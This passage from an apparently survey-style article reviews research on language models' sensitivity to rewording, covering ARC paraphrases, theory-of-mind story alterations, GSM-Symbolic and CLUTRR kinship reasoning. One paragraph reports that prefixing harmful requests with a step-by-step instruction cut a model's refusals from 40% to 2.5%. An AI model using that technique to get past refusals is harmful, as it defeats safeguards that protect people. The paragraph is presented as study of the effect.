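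A more serious problem is that the score largely measures length. The researchers divide the count of intervening words by the total number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, and divide the number of pending expectations by the length of the question. They then add that total to the score without adjusting it for length. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", the total adds 5 to the score, while the intervening words add 1/5. Longer mathematics problems also tend to contain more quantities and require more steps, so failed questions could score higher because their mathematics is harder rather than their sentences.

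The repairs are good evidence that these small models' answers often depended on how a question was presented. They don't show how much of this was due to sentence structure, or how many right answers the same treatment would have made wrong.

### Science questions reworded by another model

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) avoided the one-sided selection by rewording questions whether or not a model had answered them correctly. It used 599 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a school science benchmark with an easy and a challenging part. The models Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered the questions and reworded them for the other, leaving the answer options unchanged.

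| Model answering | Model rewording | Part of ARC | Original accuracy | Accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in all four cases. Rewording also turned some wrong answers into right ones, but less often than the reverse. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised some of the original questions or relied on patterns in their wording. He did not check whether the questions had been in the training data, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

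They also don't separate reasoning errors from errors in the rewording. Using a different model to reword the questions prevents the tested model from receiving text in its own style, but doesn't prevent mistakes. The program rejected rewordings that were empty, unchanged or much shorter than the original, but did not check whether the meaning was the same. Navarro Carranza looked through the rewordings and found some that added or left out information.

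A fairly small share of bad rewordings could account for the smaller drops in accuracy. Suppose a bad rewording removes a detail that the question needs, and the model then guesses among four options. Its chance of being right falls from 90% to 25%, a loss of 65 points. If this happened to 9% of the questions, overall accuracy would fall by about 6 points, as Qwen's did on the easy part. Mistral's 10-point drop would require bad rewordings of about 17% of the questions. People could find out whether this happened by checking the rewordings.

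Chance is harder to assess because Navarro Carranza does not report how many answers changed in each direction, which McNemar's test requires. Accuracy fell in all four comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the comparisons share models and questions.

The models also had to answer almost immediately, without working through the question first. The study is therefore some evidence that two small models were sensitive to rewording, but it can't be used to estimate how often either one reasoned incorrectly when the question was reworded accurately.

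### Stories that share a plot

Story analogies are closer to the family stories, because the solver has to look past what a story is about and compare how its events are related. In 2023, Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on this task, in addition to the letter-string problems mentioned earlier. The model read one story and chose which of two others was more analogous to it. An invented example shows how this works:

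> A farmer refused to share her well, so her neighbours stopped lending her tools.

In one candidate story, a bank refuses to share its data, so other banks stop lending it money. In the other, the banks stop lending first, so the bank refuses to share its data. Both contain the same events and almost the same words. Only the first matches the farmer's story, because there too a refusal causes the loss of help. A model that compares only topics or individual events has no good basis for choosing between the candidates.

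GPT-3 chose the right story more often than chance, but less often than people did. This suggests that it used some information about how the events were connected. However, the stories came from psychology experiments published decades earlier, so the model could have learned from them or from discussions of them. Each story also had only one wording, so the results can't show how much the choice depended on particular phrases.

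Lewis and Mitchell later tested GPT models and people on variations of these problems, swapping the order of the two candidates but keeping the stories word for word the same. The order affected the GPT models' accuracy but not people's. Position therefore influenced the models' choices. Since the text didn't change, the effect can't come from the wording of the stories or from a failure to recognise the connection between events in one of them. A model that always picks the first candidate would get every problem right in one order and every problem wrong in the other, so researchers need to test both orders before drawing conclusions about analogies.

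Lewis and Mitchell also reworded the stories, but the results were less clear, and they concluded only that the GPT models may be more sensitive to paraphrasing than people. Comparing the models with people helps to control for rewordings that are harder to follow. But people and models may find different sentences difficult, so a larger drop in the models' performance could come from misreading a story as well as from comparing its events incorrectly. Asking what caused what in each reworded story, before asking which two stories match, would help to separate these possibilities.

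## Similar words with a different answer

A model that ignores the story, like the program that always outputs "grandfather", can pass every invariance test. Sensitivity tests expose such a model by editing the story so that the right answer changes but most of the wording stays the same.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned this idea into a general method. They recommend that dataset builders make small changes by hand to items in their test sets, usually changes that alter the right answer. The altered versions of an item form its *contrast set*. In one dataset, a model has to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions opposes the claim that pupils should wear them. If the claim is changed to say that schools should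 ban uniforms, the same statement supports it.

The writers don't look at a model's answers while they work, because they might then tailor the changes to that model's mistakes. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models of the time scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the altered items. They also measured how often a model got an item and all its altered versions right. On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the altered reviews, and it got every review right in 77.8% of the sets.

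Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can show that a system uses a wrong decision rule, but passing the set doesn't prove the rule is right, because nobody can write every possible variation. The counting system described earlier, for example, would pass some contrast sets.

### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Stories about false belief make good sensitivity tests because the answer depends on what a character has seen, which a few words can change. Psychologists use them to test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. In one classic type, the *unexpected-contents* story, Sam finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but full of popcorn. She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. After reading the label, she should believe that the bag contains chocolate.

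In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 handled such stories roughly as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gave the same model altered versions of the stories and measured the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
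|---|---|---|
| None | chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to think chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes him | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |

A rule that always outputs the word on the label would give the same answers, but GPT-3.5 did not rely on the label alone. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the model favoured "popcorn", at 58%. Ullman had first reported the opposite, apparently because his prompt had an extra space before one sentence. With that space, "chocolate" was ahead at 53%.

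Ullman also altered a *moved-object* story. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When John returns, he should think the cat is still in the basket. GPT-3.5 assigned at least 94% probability to the original container even when both containers were transparent, when the cat sat on them instead of in them, or when Mark had phoned John about the move. It assigned 99% to the basket when the question was what Mark believed, although Mark had moved the cat. This last result is harder to interpret because the story also states that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which may suggest that the cat moved again.

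Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and fails on 213 × 261, nobody would conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. The comparison is fair if the altered stories require only reasoning about belief, but some may require more. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This would be a gap in everyday knowledge about seeing, but it doesn't explain the errors about Sam's own label, where she knows what is in the bag because she filled it.

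### Better on the originals, worse on the alterations

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested 15 models on six collections of problems about people's thoughts and feelings. No model did well on all six. One collection, which they wrote themselves, contained 183 questions based on Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations.

GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on the original moved-object stories. When the containers were transparent, or when "on" replaced "in", it answered 0% correctly. Guessing between two containers would give about 50%, so GPT-4 was systematically choosing the place where the object had been. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two alterations. Only 73 of the 183 questions concern moved objects, so the percentages come from small groups, but a fall to zero is unlikely to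 be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people rarely write stories in which everyone knows the truth, so models learn to predict that a character will be mistaken. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character can't read.

They also wrote bag stories in which the label is correct, because Kosinski had used only stories with a mistaken character. Most of the newer models did well on these, but that doesn't show they could tell true beliefs from false ones, because the word on the label is the right answer in both kinds of story. Only the alterations separate a model that tracks what Sam knows from one that copies the label.

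### Altered stories and reasoning models

By 2026, the alterations had been public for three years and might have been in any model's training data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore used newly written stories with the same alterations, two items for each. A response earned full marks only if both the answer and the reasoning were right.

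On the ten items that did not involve moved objects in plain sight, Anthropic's Claude earned all ten points with its reasoning mode on and seven with it off. DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini earned nine each, and GPT-5 earned 8.5. The other four items used transparent containers or replaced "in" with "on". GPT-5 earned half marks on the two with transparent containers, and no other model earned any points on these four items.

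In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. The summary of Claude's reasoning calls this a classic false-belief task and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. It doesn't mention that the flower is now in plain view.

de Haan and colleagues argue that these two alterations are not trivial, because a reader has to picture the room to notice that the object is visible. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models with reasoning switched on generally solved the story about a transparent container with a misleading label. They may have been following a familiar plot. But the intended answer is also less secure here than for the bag, because a person who comes back for a flower might well go straight to where she left it. Without people's answers to the same items, the shared failure doesn't settle which explanation is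 right.

A larger comparison gives better evidence that some reasoning models expect characters to be mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reproduce Kim and colleagues' results on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded collection of stories about moved objects. The character has a false belief in some stories and a true belief in others. The table shows accuracy in per cent. *Effort* is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

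| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, so its average hardly changed. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a 37-point gain. In contrast, the full o1 model improved on true beliefs, from 37.0% accuracy at low effort to 49.0% at high effort, and stayed above 95% on false beliefs. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

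### People slip too

People also make mistakes on altered versions of familiar puzzles. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If such a mistake doesn't prove that a person lacks the relevant knowledge, it is unclear why a similar mistake should prove that a model does.

Some of the models' errors do look like slips. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it changed its answer to toys, because Jake had packed the box. The relevant facts could evidently affect its output, but they didn't affect its first answer.

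The objection is weaker as a general defence, because people slip less often on most altered items. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their datasets, with nobody answering items they had altered. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on those datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2. Researchers who know what a test is for are probably more careful than most readers, so the comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage. Still, people's occasional slips are very different from GPT-4's score of 0%.

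### An irrelevant clause in an arithmetic problem

A result on school mathematics problems also fits the idea that models treat every detail as important. Besides varying the names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

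In 2024 tests, added clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, lost 17.5. The clauses require no extra calculation, so harder arithmetic can't explain these drops, though it might explain some of the earlier ones. The models seem to have relied on a habit of using every number, which works on ordinary school problems because nearly every number in them matters.

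This is an invariance test, because the right answer stays at 190. A model could pass it by ignoring every remark that begins with "but". To rule that out, researchers would need a matching problem in which Oliver throws away five rotten kiwis, making the correct answer 185.

The accuracy drops measured in 2024 are weak evidence about current models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the LessWrong post that treats the benchmark as saturated, mainly tested clauses of this kind. How much these clauses still lower the accuracy of the leading models of late 2026 is an open question.

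### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

A model may also rely on the grammar of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built training data in which each kind of fact had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. Statements about which country a place is in always followed one sequence, and statements about genre followed another. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models could complete pairs such as Paris and France.

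Some test sentences kept the original pattern but replaced words with near-opposites or with random words of the same part of speech. In an invented example, "Where is Paris located?" becomes "Where is Paris undefined?" or "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Other test sentences paraphrased the original in a new pattern or used the pattern of a different kind of fact. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the original pair.

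| Test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Same pattern, opposites | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Same pattern, random words | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| Paraphrase in a new pattern | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Pattern from another kind of fact | 42 | 51 | 40 |

Using opposites hardly affected the models' answers, so they kept producing the trained answer when the sentence no longer supported it. Random words mostly destroyed performance even though the pattern was intact, which suggests that the models needed a sentence that was at least roughly fluent as well as the pattern.

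The drop with a borrowed pattern is harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made the wording vague, with phrases such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that no word would reveal the kind of fact. The sentence as a whole, including its pattern, was then the only clue to whether the model should supply a country, a genre or something else. A model that uses this clue does what the training data require, much as the restaurant networks learned to infer distance from price. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to link a sentence pattern to a kind of fact, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training data require them to.

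To look for the effect in existing models, the researchers used instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. They replaced words with synonyms in the instructions for classifying tweets as positive or negative. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% with "in-domain" instructions and 36% with "cross-domain" ones. OLMo 2 7B's was 85% and 48%.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers counted an instruction as in-domain for an item if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it hadn't. An instruction that worked once is likely to work again with a few words replaced by synonyms, whatever the reason it worked. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2, and they tested no reasoning models.

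In another experiment by Shaib and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When they put an instruction from a collection of step-by-step explanations in front of each request, it refused only 2.5%. They attribute the drop to the link between sentence patterns and subject areas. But with synonyms in the instruction, which keep the pattern, the model still refused 35.7%, so the exact words seem to have mattered much more than the grammar.

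### Nested sentences about unlikely events

CenterBench tests grammar by keeping the structure of a sentence and making its events implausible. For *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with nested clauses and 9,720 questions about them. Half of the sentences are plausible, like "The cat that the dog chased meowed." The others have the same syntax but give people, animals and vehicles each other's usual actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." A reader can tell from the grammar that the mailman seated the waiter, but knowing who usually does what doesn't help.

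The nesting goes from one level to six. At level two, the cat becomes "the cat that the dog that the boy saw chased". The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80% at level one to between 24% and 52% at level six. The models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at the first two levels, but a gap opened at level three and exceeded nine points by level six.

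Claude's results on the easiest questions, which ask who did what, show the gap most clearly. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Nesting level | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
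| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, Claude apparently made up for difficult grammar with knowledge of what usually happens. This knowledge did not always help. On questions about an event's consequences, the three models averaged 20.4% on implausible sentences but only 14.8% on plausible ones.

The size of the gap depends on how one summarises it. Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude over all combinations of level and question type. When its published scores are averaged over levels and difficulty, Claude does only about eight points better on the plausible sentences, because the gap is small or reversed on many of the harder questions.

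The paired sentences also contain different words, so plausibility may not be the only cause. Some implausible sentences string verbs and prepositions together, as in "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which makes it hard to see where one verb ends and the next begins. The researchers reply that unusual combinations of words are part of what makes a sentence implausible. Swapping two nouns within one sentence would test plausibility better, since the words would stay the same.

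They also ran a small study in which 24 volunteers each read one sentence. People did better on the plausible sentence at levels two and four, but on the implausible one at level three. The researchers contrast this irregular pattern with the models' steadily growing gap. However, each human score comes from three people answering questions about a single sentence, so one awkward sentence could produce the irregularity.

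Reasoning almost closed Claude's gap on the easiest questions, but on medium questions, which include counting the people or things in a sentence, Claude's accuracy on implausible level-one sentences fell from 95.0% to 82.5% with reasoning on. In some traces, DeepSeek and Claude reached the right count and then rejected it. Reasoning also helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so it did not make them less dependent on plausibility.

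In one trace, Gemini assigned the action "cycled around" to a bicycle because that made sense, although the bicycle was grammatically the subject of "orbited". In another sentence, the grammatical reading was that a teacher read a mailman his rights, but Gemini answered that nobody in the sentence did so. Claude named the teacher after 601 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and DeepSeek did so after 3,498.

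## Family stories given to current language models

Most of the networks in the original CLUTRR experiments learned about family relations only from the training stories. Current language models have already been trained on a vast number of sentences containing words such as "grandfather" and "daughter-in-law", so researchers often test them on CLUTRR stories without further training.

Pre-training makes some failures easier to interpret. If a model can explain what a grandfather is but gets a long chain of family relations wrong, a missing definition is probably not the cause. But pre-training also makes passing a test on new wordings weaker evidence that a model doesn't rely on familiar wording, because the pre-training text may have contained similar sentences. CLUTRR has been public since 2019, so a model's training data may even include the test stories and their answers.

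### New to one network, familiar to another

In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), Alibaba's pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B read each sentence of a text, and a small network trained from scratch learned to chain the facts. The texts consisted of statements such as "Tom Baker's mother is Maria Lopez", and the question was whether one person was another's ancestor.

The statements came in eight wordings, two of which Mohsenvand kept out of the small network's training. These two were held out only in a limited sense, because Qwen had probably processed many similar sentences and the small network received only the parent-child relations that Qwen identified, never the wording. The new wordings therefore tested how well Qwen identified those relations, which it did correctly for 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences.

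Qwen did no better than chance when it answered questions by itself about texts with 64 or more statements. The small network, trained on texts of at most 16 statements, used a majority vote over Qwen's readings of sentences with the same wording and answered every test question correctly, even with 1,000 statements. Qwen's failure on long texts therefore can't be due to misreading individual sentences.

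Models can also misinterpret familiar words. A smaller version of Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly identified the parent in sentences with "a parent of" only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Recent scores on CLUTRR

CLUTRR's crowd-written stories are harder to read than these statements. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on about 1,050 of the stories, with two to ten facts each. A later version includes OpenAI's GPT-5.

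The table compares the percentage of correct answers from three methods. In the first, the prompt contained the story, the question and a list of permitted relations. In the second, the prompt also contained solved examples with written steps. In the third, the model only extracted the facts, and a program combined them using rules written by experts.

| Model | Question only | Examples with steps | Program combines the facts |
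|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.2 | 52.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 57.6 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 57.4 | 67.6 |
| o1-mini | 58.4 | 61.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 28.6 | 55.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 73.2 | 70.2 | 72.3 |

GPT-5 at medium effort did best with every method. Reasoning models also led in the CLUTRR runs without solved examples in *PBEBench* (2025).

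At minimal effort, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o when given only the question. GPT-5's score rose by almost 37 points when the program combined the facts. The model must have extracted enough facts for a right answer in about two thirds of the stories, so many of its failures without the program probably came from errors in combining them. At medium effort, the program didn't improve the score, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from misreading the stories or from flaws in the stories and their labels.

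The scoring in the third column is somewhat lenient, because the program could output several relations and Zhang and colleagues counted the answer as right if one of them matched. Each score comes from a single run.

Mohsenvand used the same test file. Qwen2.5-7B, working step by step on its own, got 33.3% of the stories right. Adding a small network to chain the relations it read raised this to 64.6%, higher than the best results without hand-written rules for Llama 3 70B (56.3%) and GPT-4o (61.9%). GPT-5, a leading reasoning model that the researchers did not train on CLUTRR, scored highest among the systems without hand-written rules, at 73.2%. The ranking is rough because the systems used different prompts and training.

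Accuracy depended on chain length, which average scores don't show. On stories with ten facts, Qwen alone got 30% right, and an early version of the combined system got 51%. When the small network received the true facts instead of Qwen's readings, it got all 826 stories with five to ten facts right. It missed nine shorter stories, in which CLUTRR's own rules lead to two different relations. Mohsenvand had scored four earlier versions of this network on the test stories, so its near-perfect result partly reflects repeated tries. The result is still strong evidence that the combined system's errors on long stories came from Qwen's readings.

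Qwen identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read every fact correctly in about 78% of two-fact stories (0.886²) but only 30% of ten-fact stories (0.886¹⁰). It also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that had no stated relation. The combined system can do better than 30% because it uses the probabilities of Qwen's readings and because some misreadings are harmless.

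Mohsenvand also cites a system that uses a model's written reasoning to learn rules for combining relations. On its own sample of stories with eight to ten facts, the system scored 62% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how well GPT-5.4 would do alone.

Part of the combined system's improvement came from a shortcut. Mohsenvand trained an extra component to convert Qwen's internal state into relations, using only the final answers as feedback. This raised the CLUTRR score from 56.5% to 64.6%, but the share of stated relations that the system named correctly fell from 88.6% to between 76.5% and 79.1%. The component had started to give some relations names that were wrong for the sentence but that the small network's rules turned into the right final answer.

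### Stories with more than one right answer

Some errors on CLUTRR are debatable. In one solved example from Zhang and colleagues' prompts, Edd has a sister, Marion, and a son, Washington, who goes to the cinema with his uncle Bird. The question is how Bird is related to Marion.

The label is "brother", and the written solution reasons that Washington's uncle must be Edd's brother and therefore Marion's. But people can be uncles in other ways:

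| How Bird is Washington's uncle | What he is to Marion |
|---|---|
| He is Edd's brother. | brother |
| He is Marion's husband. | husband |
| He is married to another of Edd's sisters. | brother-in-law |
| He is the brother of Washington's mother. | no common English word |

"Brother" and "husband" are both permitted answers. "Husband" fits the story, but the scoring counts it as wrong. "Brother" may be the more natural guess, but it does not follow from the text.

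In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined 4,361 CLUTRR questions with chains of two to eight facts. They found that about 47% depend on an ambiguous step, where a step-relation or in-law could make a different answer correct. The four ambiguous steps are a grandparent's child, an uncle or aunt's child, a child's spouse, and a grandchild's spouse. The other 2,307 questions include none of these steps.

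CLUTRR's rules give the expected answer for 2,306 of these 2,307 questions, but also for about 99% of the full set. The labels are therefore consistent with the rules, but a model given only an ordinary story cannot determine which assumptions the rules make about families.

A solver that got every unambiguous question right and guessed at random between two possible answers on the rest would score about 76%. Real models can do better by guessing the conventional answer. With reasoning on, GPT-5 got 91.7% of a 264-question subset right when it was given only the facts it needed, as a list.

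The prompt can remove this advantage. Accuracy on the same subset fell to 44.7% when the prompt allowed GPT-5 to reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, and rose to 89.0% when the researchers added CLUTRR's rules to that prompt. GPT-5 could evidently combine the facts in most of these questions, and much of the drop occurred because the first prompt left out the benchmark's conventions. Replying "insufficient" to the story about Bird would be good reasoning but would lower the score.

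Ambiguous labels can't be the whole reason for GPT-5's 73.2% score on the crowd-written stories, since many of the questions given as lists were ambiguous too. Stories are harder to read than lists, and some contain garbled sentences, such as one in which Washington "bought to dress for his father". But the two tests also differed in chain length, effort setting and irrelevant facts, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure the effect of wording.

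Ambiguity can also distort a comparison of rewordings, and restricting such a test to the unambiguous questions would reduce this risk.

### Families described in invented words

Pashby's problems that use invented words help show how much models depend on familiar kinship terms. A model may have read many sentences about siblings, but it is unlikely to have learned in pre-training that "wug" means "sibling".

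For one of the 500 families, one version of the problem states that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is a parent of Eric. The other version defines wug(x, y) as "x and y are siblings" and nuk(x, y) as "x is a parent of y", then states wug(Julia, Ben) and nuk(Ben, Eric). Both versions give everyone's sex in plain English. The question in both is how Julia is related to Eric, and the right answer is "aunt".

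Pashby tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Google's Gemma 4 on a local computer, and the larger Qwen3.8-Max online. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the models answered without showing any working.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 |
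| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 |

All four gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 4 26B, for example, solved 135 families only in ordinary words and 2 only in invented ones.

In one problem, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right in ordinary words, but in invented words three answered "husband", which is what Adam is to Kevin, and Gemma 4 26B answered "brother-in-law". The first error might come from losing track of whom the question is about, and the second from combining the relations incorrectly.

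Qwen3.8-27B's large gap is partly due to its choice of answer words. Only 394 of its 500 answers in ordinary words and 253 in invented words were among the permitted relations. Many of the others were kinship terms outside the list, such as the gender-neutral "grandchild". Among its permitted answers, 82.0% were right in ordinary words and 57.3% in invented ones. These percentages come from different sets of families, so the difference between them doesn't show how large the gap would be if every answer were permitted. The other three models nearly always gave a permitted answer, so their gaps can't be explained this way.

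Qwen3.8-Max's gap came mostly from families where the answer was a great-aunt or great-uncle. The gap was 31.8 points on those 66 families and 1.4 points on the other 434, which is small enough to be due to chance. Describing the largest model as generally dependent on familiar kinship words would therefore be misleading. The three local models still had gaps of 41.7, 22.8 and 9.0 points on the same 434 families.

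The invented version differs in length and in the order of its facts, and it also uses a logical notation and requires the model to look up definitions. Any of these differences could lower accuracy. Order matters for some models, since seven open models without reasoning lost between 5 and 25 points when Jwa and colleagues shuffled facts that had been listed in order along the chain from one person to the other. But Pashby shuffled the facts independently for each version, so over 500 families each version should get the easier order about equally often. Length, notation and definitions are therefore more plausible causes of a consistent gap.

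### Telling the model which answers are allowed

In a follow-up, Pashby kept reasoning off and varied the instructions for answering. One prompt asked for a relation without listing the options. Another listed the 15 permitted relations, and a third gave each relation a letter and asked for the letter. These prompts also contained extra people and facts, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

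| Model and type of answer | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no list | 92.0 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, list | 95.6 | 91.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, letters | 99.4 | 99.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no list | 61.2 | 49.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, list | 78.8 | 88.6 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, letters | 87.2 | 89.0 | −1.8 |

The list raised Gemma's score on the invented words by 35 points, although it adds nothing to their definitions. Gemma could evidently solve many of the problems it had got wrong without the list. The list may have helped it find the right English word at the end, or may have ruled out answers it would otherwise have given. The list reversed the gap for Qwen.

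These results suggest that the original gap is not a fixed limit on what the models can do with unfamiliar words. They also mean that two researchers using rewording tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if only one of them lists the possible answers.

### Whether written reasoning removes the dependence

Allowing the models to reason had a similar effect. The next table compares Pashby's original runs, which had reasoning off, with runs that allowed up to 512 tokens of reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary words, then with invented words.

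| Model | Reasoning off | Up to 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2 / 39.8 | 83.6 / 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.8 / 82.4 | 99.8 / 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 / 86.2 | 99.6 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 / 93.0 | 96.8 / 95.4 |

The three local models almost closed the gap, mainly by doing better with the invented words. Qwen3.8-Max's gap also shrank, but partly because it did slightly worse with ordinary words.

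For Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, the scores with reasoning off differ from the direct-answer scores given earlier. In the original runs, about 40% of these two models' answers had several lines, so switching off the reasoning channel did not stop them from writing out steps. Pashby reran both with a 16-token limit to get direct answers. Studies that only switch off a model's reasoning mode may therefore underestimate how much written steps help.

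When limited to 32 tokens of reasoning, all four models did worse on the invented words than with reasoning off, possibly because they had to stop before they finished their working.

GPT-5's results on CLUTRR also suggest that the steps themselves matter. At minimal effort, solved examples without steps raised its score only from 28.6% to 31.9%, while examples with steps raised it to 55.2%.

Written reasoning could close the gap even if the model still relies on familiar words. The model might first translate nuk(Ben, Eric) into "Ben is Eric's parent" and then solve the problem in ordinary words, so its final answers would no longer depend on the words in the prompt. Pashby tried to test this by telling the models not to translate, but they translated anyway.

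Some of the dependence on wording may have moved from the problem to the written working of reasoning models. Experiments published in 2026 give this some support. The models recovered from most disturbances to their working but were sensitive to its style, which should make little difference to a model that uses only the facts and steps in the working.

A more direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers could let a model translate a family problem into ordinary words, stop it, replace the kinship terms in what it has written with the invented ones, and let it continue. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the model needed familiar words to combine the relations. The interruption itself might cause errors, so as a control they would have to interrupt other attempts and resume them with the text unchanged.

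Where the translation happens may not matter to someone who only needs correct answers, as long as the model can reason long enough to complete it. It matters more when a system limits reasoning to save time or money, because the model's answers could then depend on wording again.

None of these works tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most recent OpenAI model with its own CLUTRR score in these works is GPT-5, from 2025, and the only Claude model is 3.7 Sonnet. Pashby's short chains would probably be too easy for stronger models, since Gemma 4 31B with reasoning on already gets over 99% right in both versions. A useful test of the newest models would need longer chains, and labels that follow from the facts given.

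## Training on varied wordings and what changes inside the network

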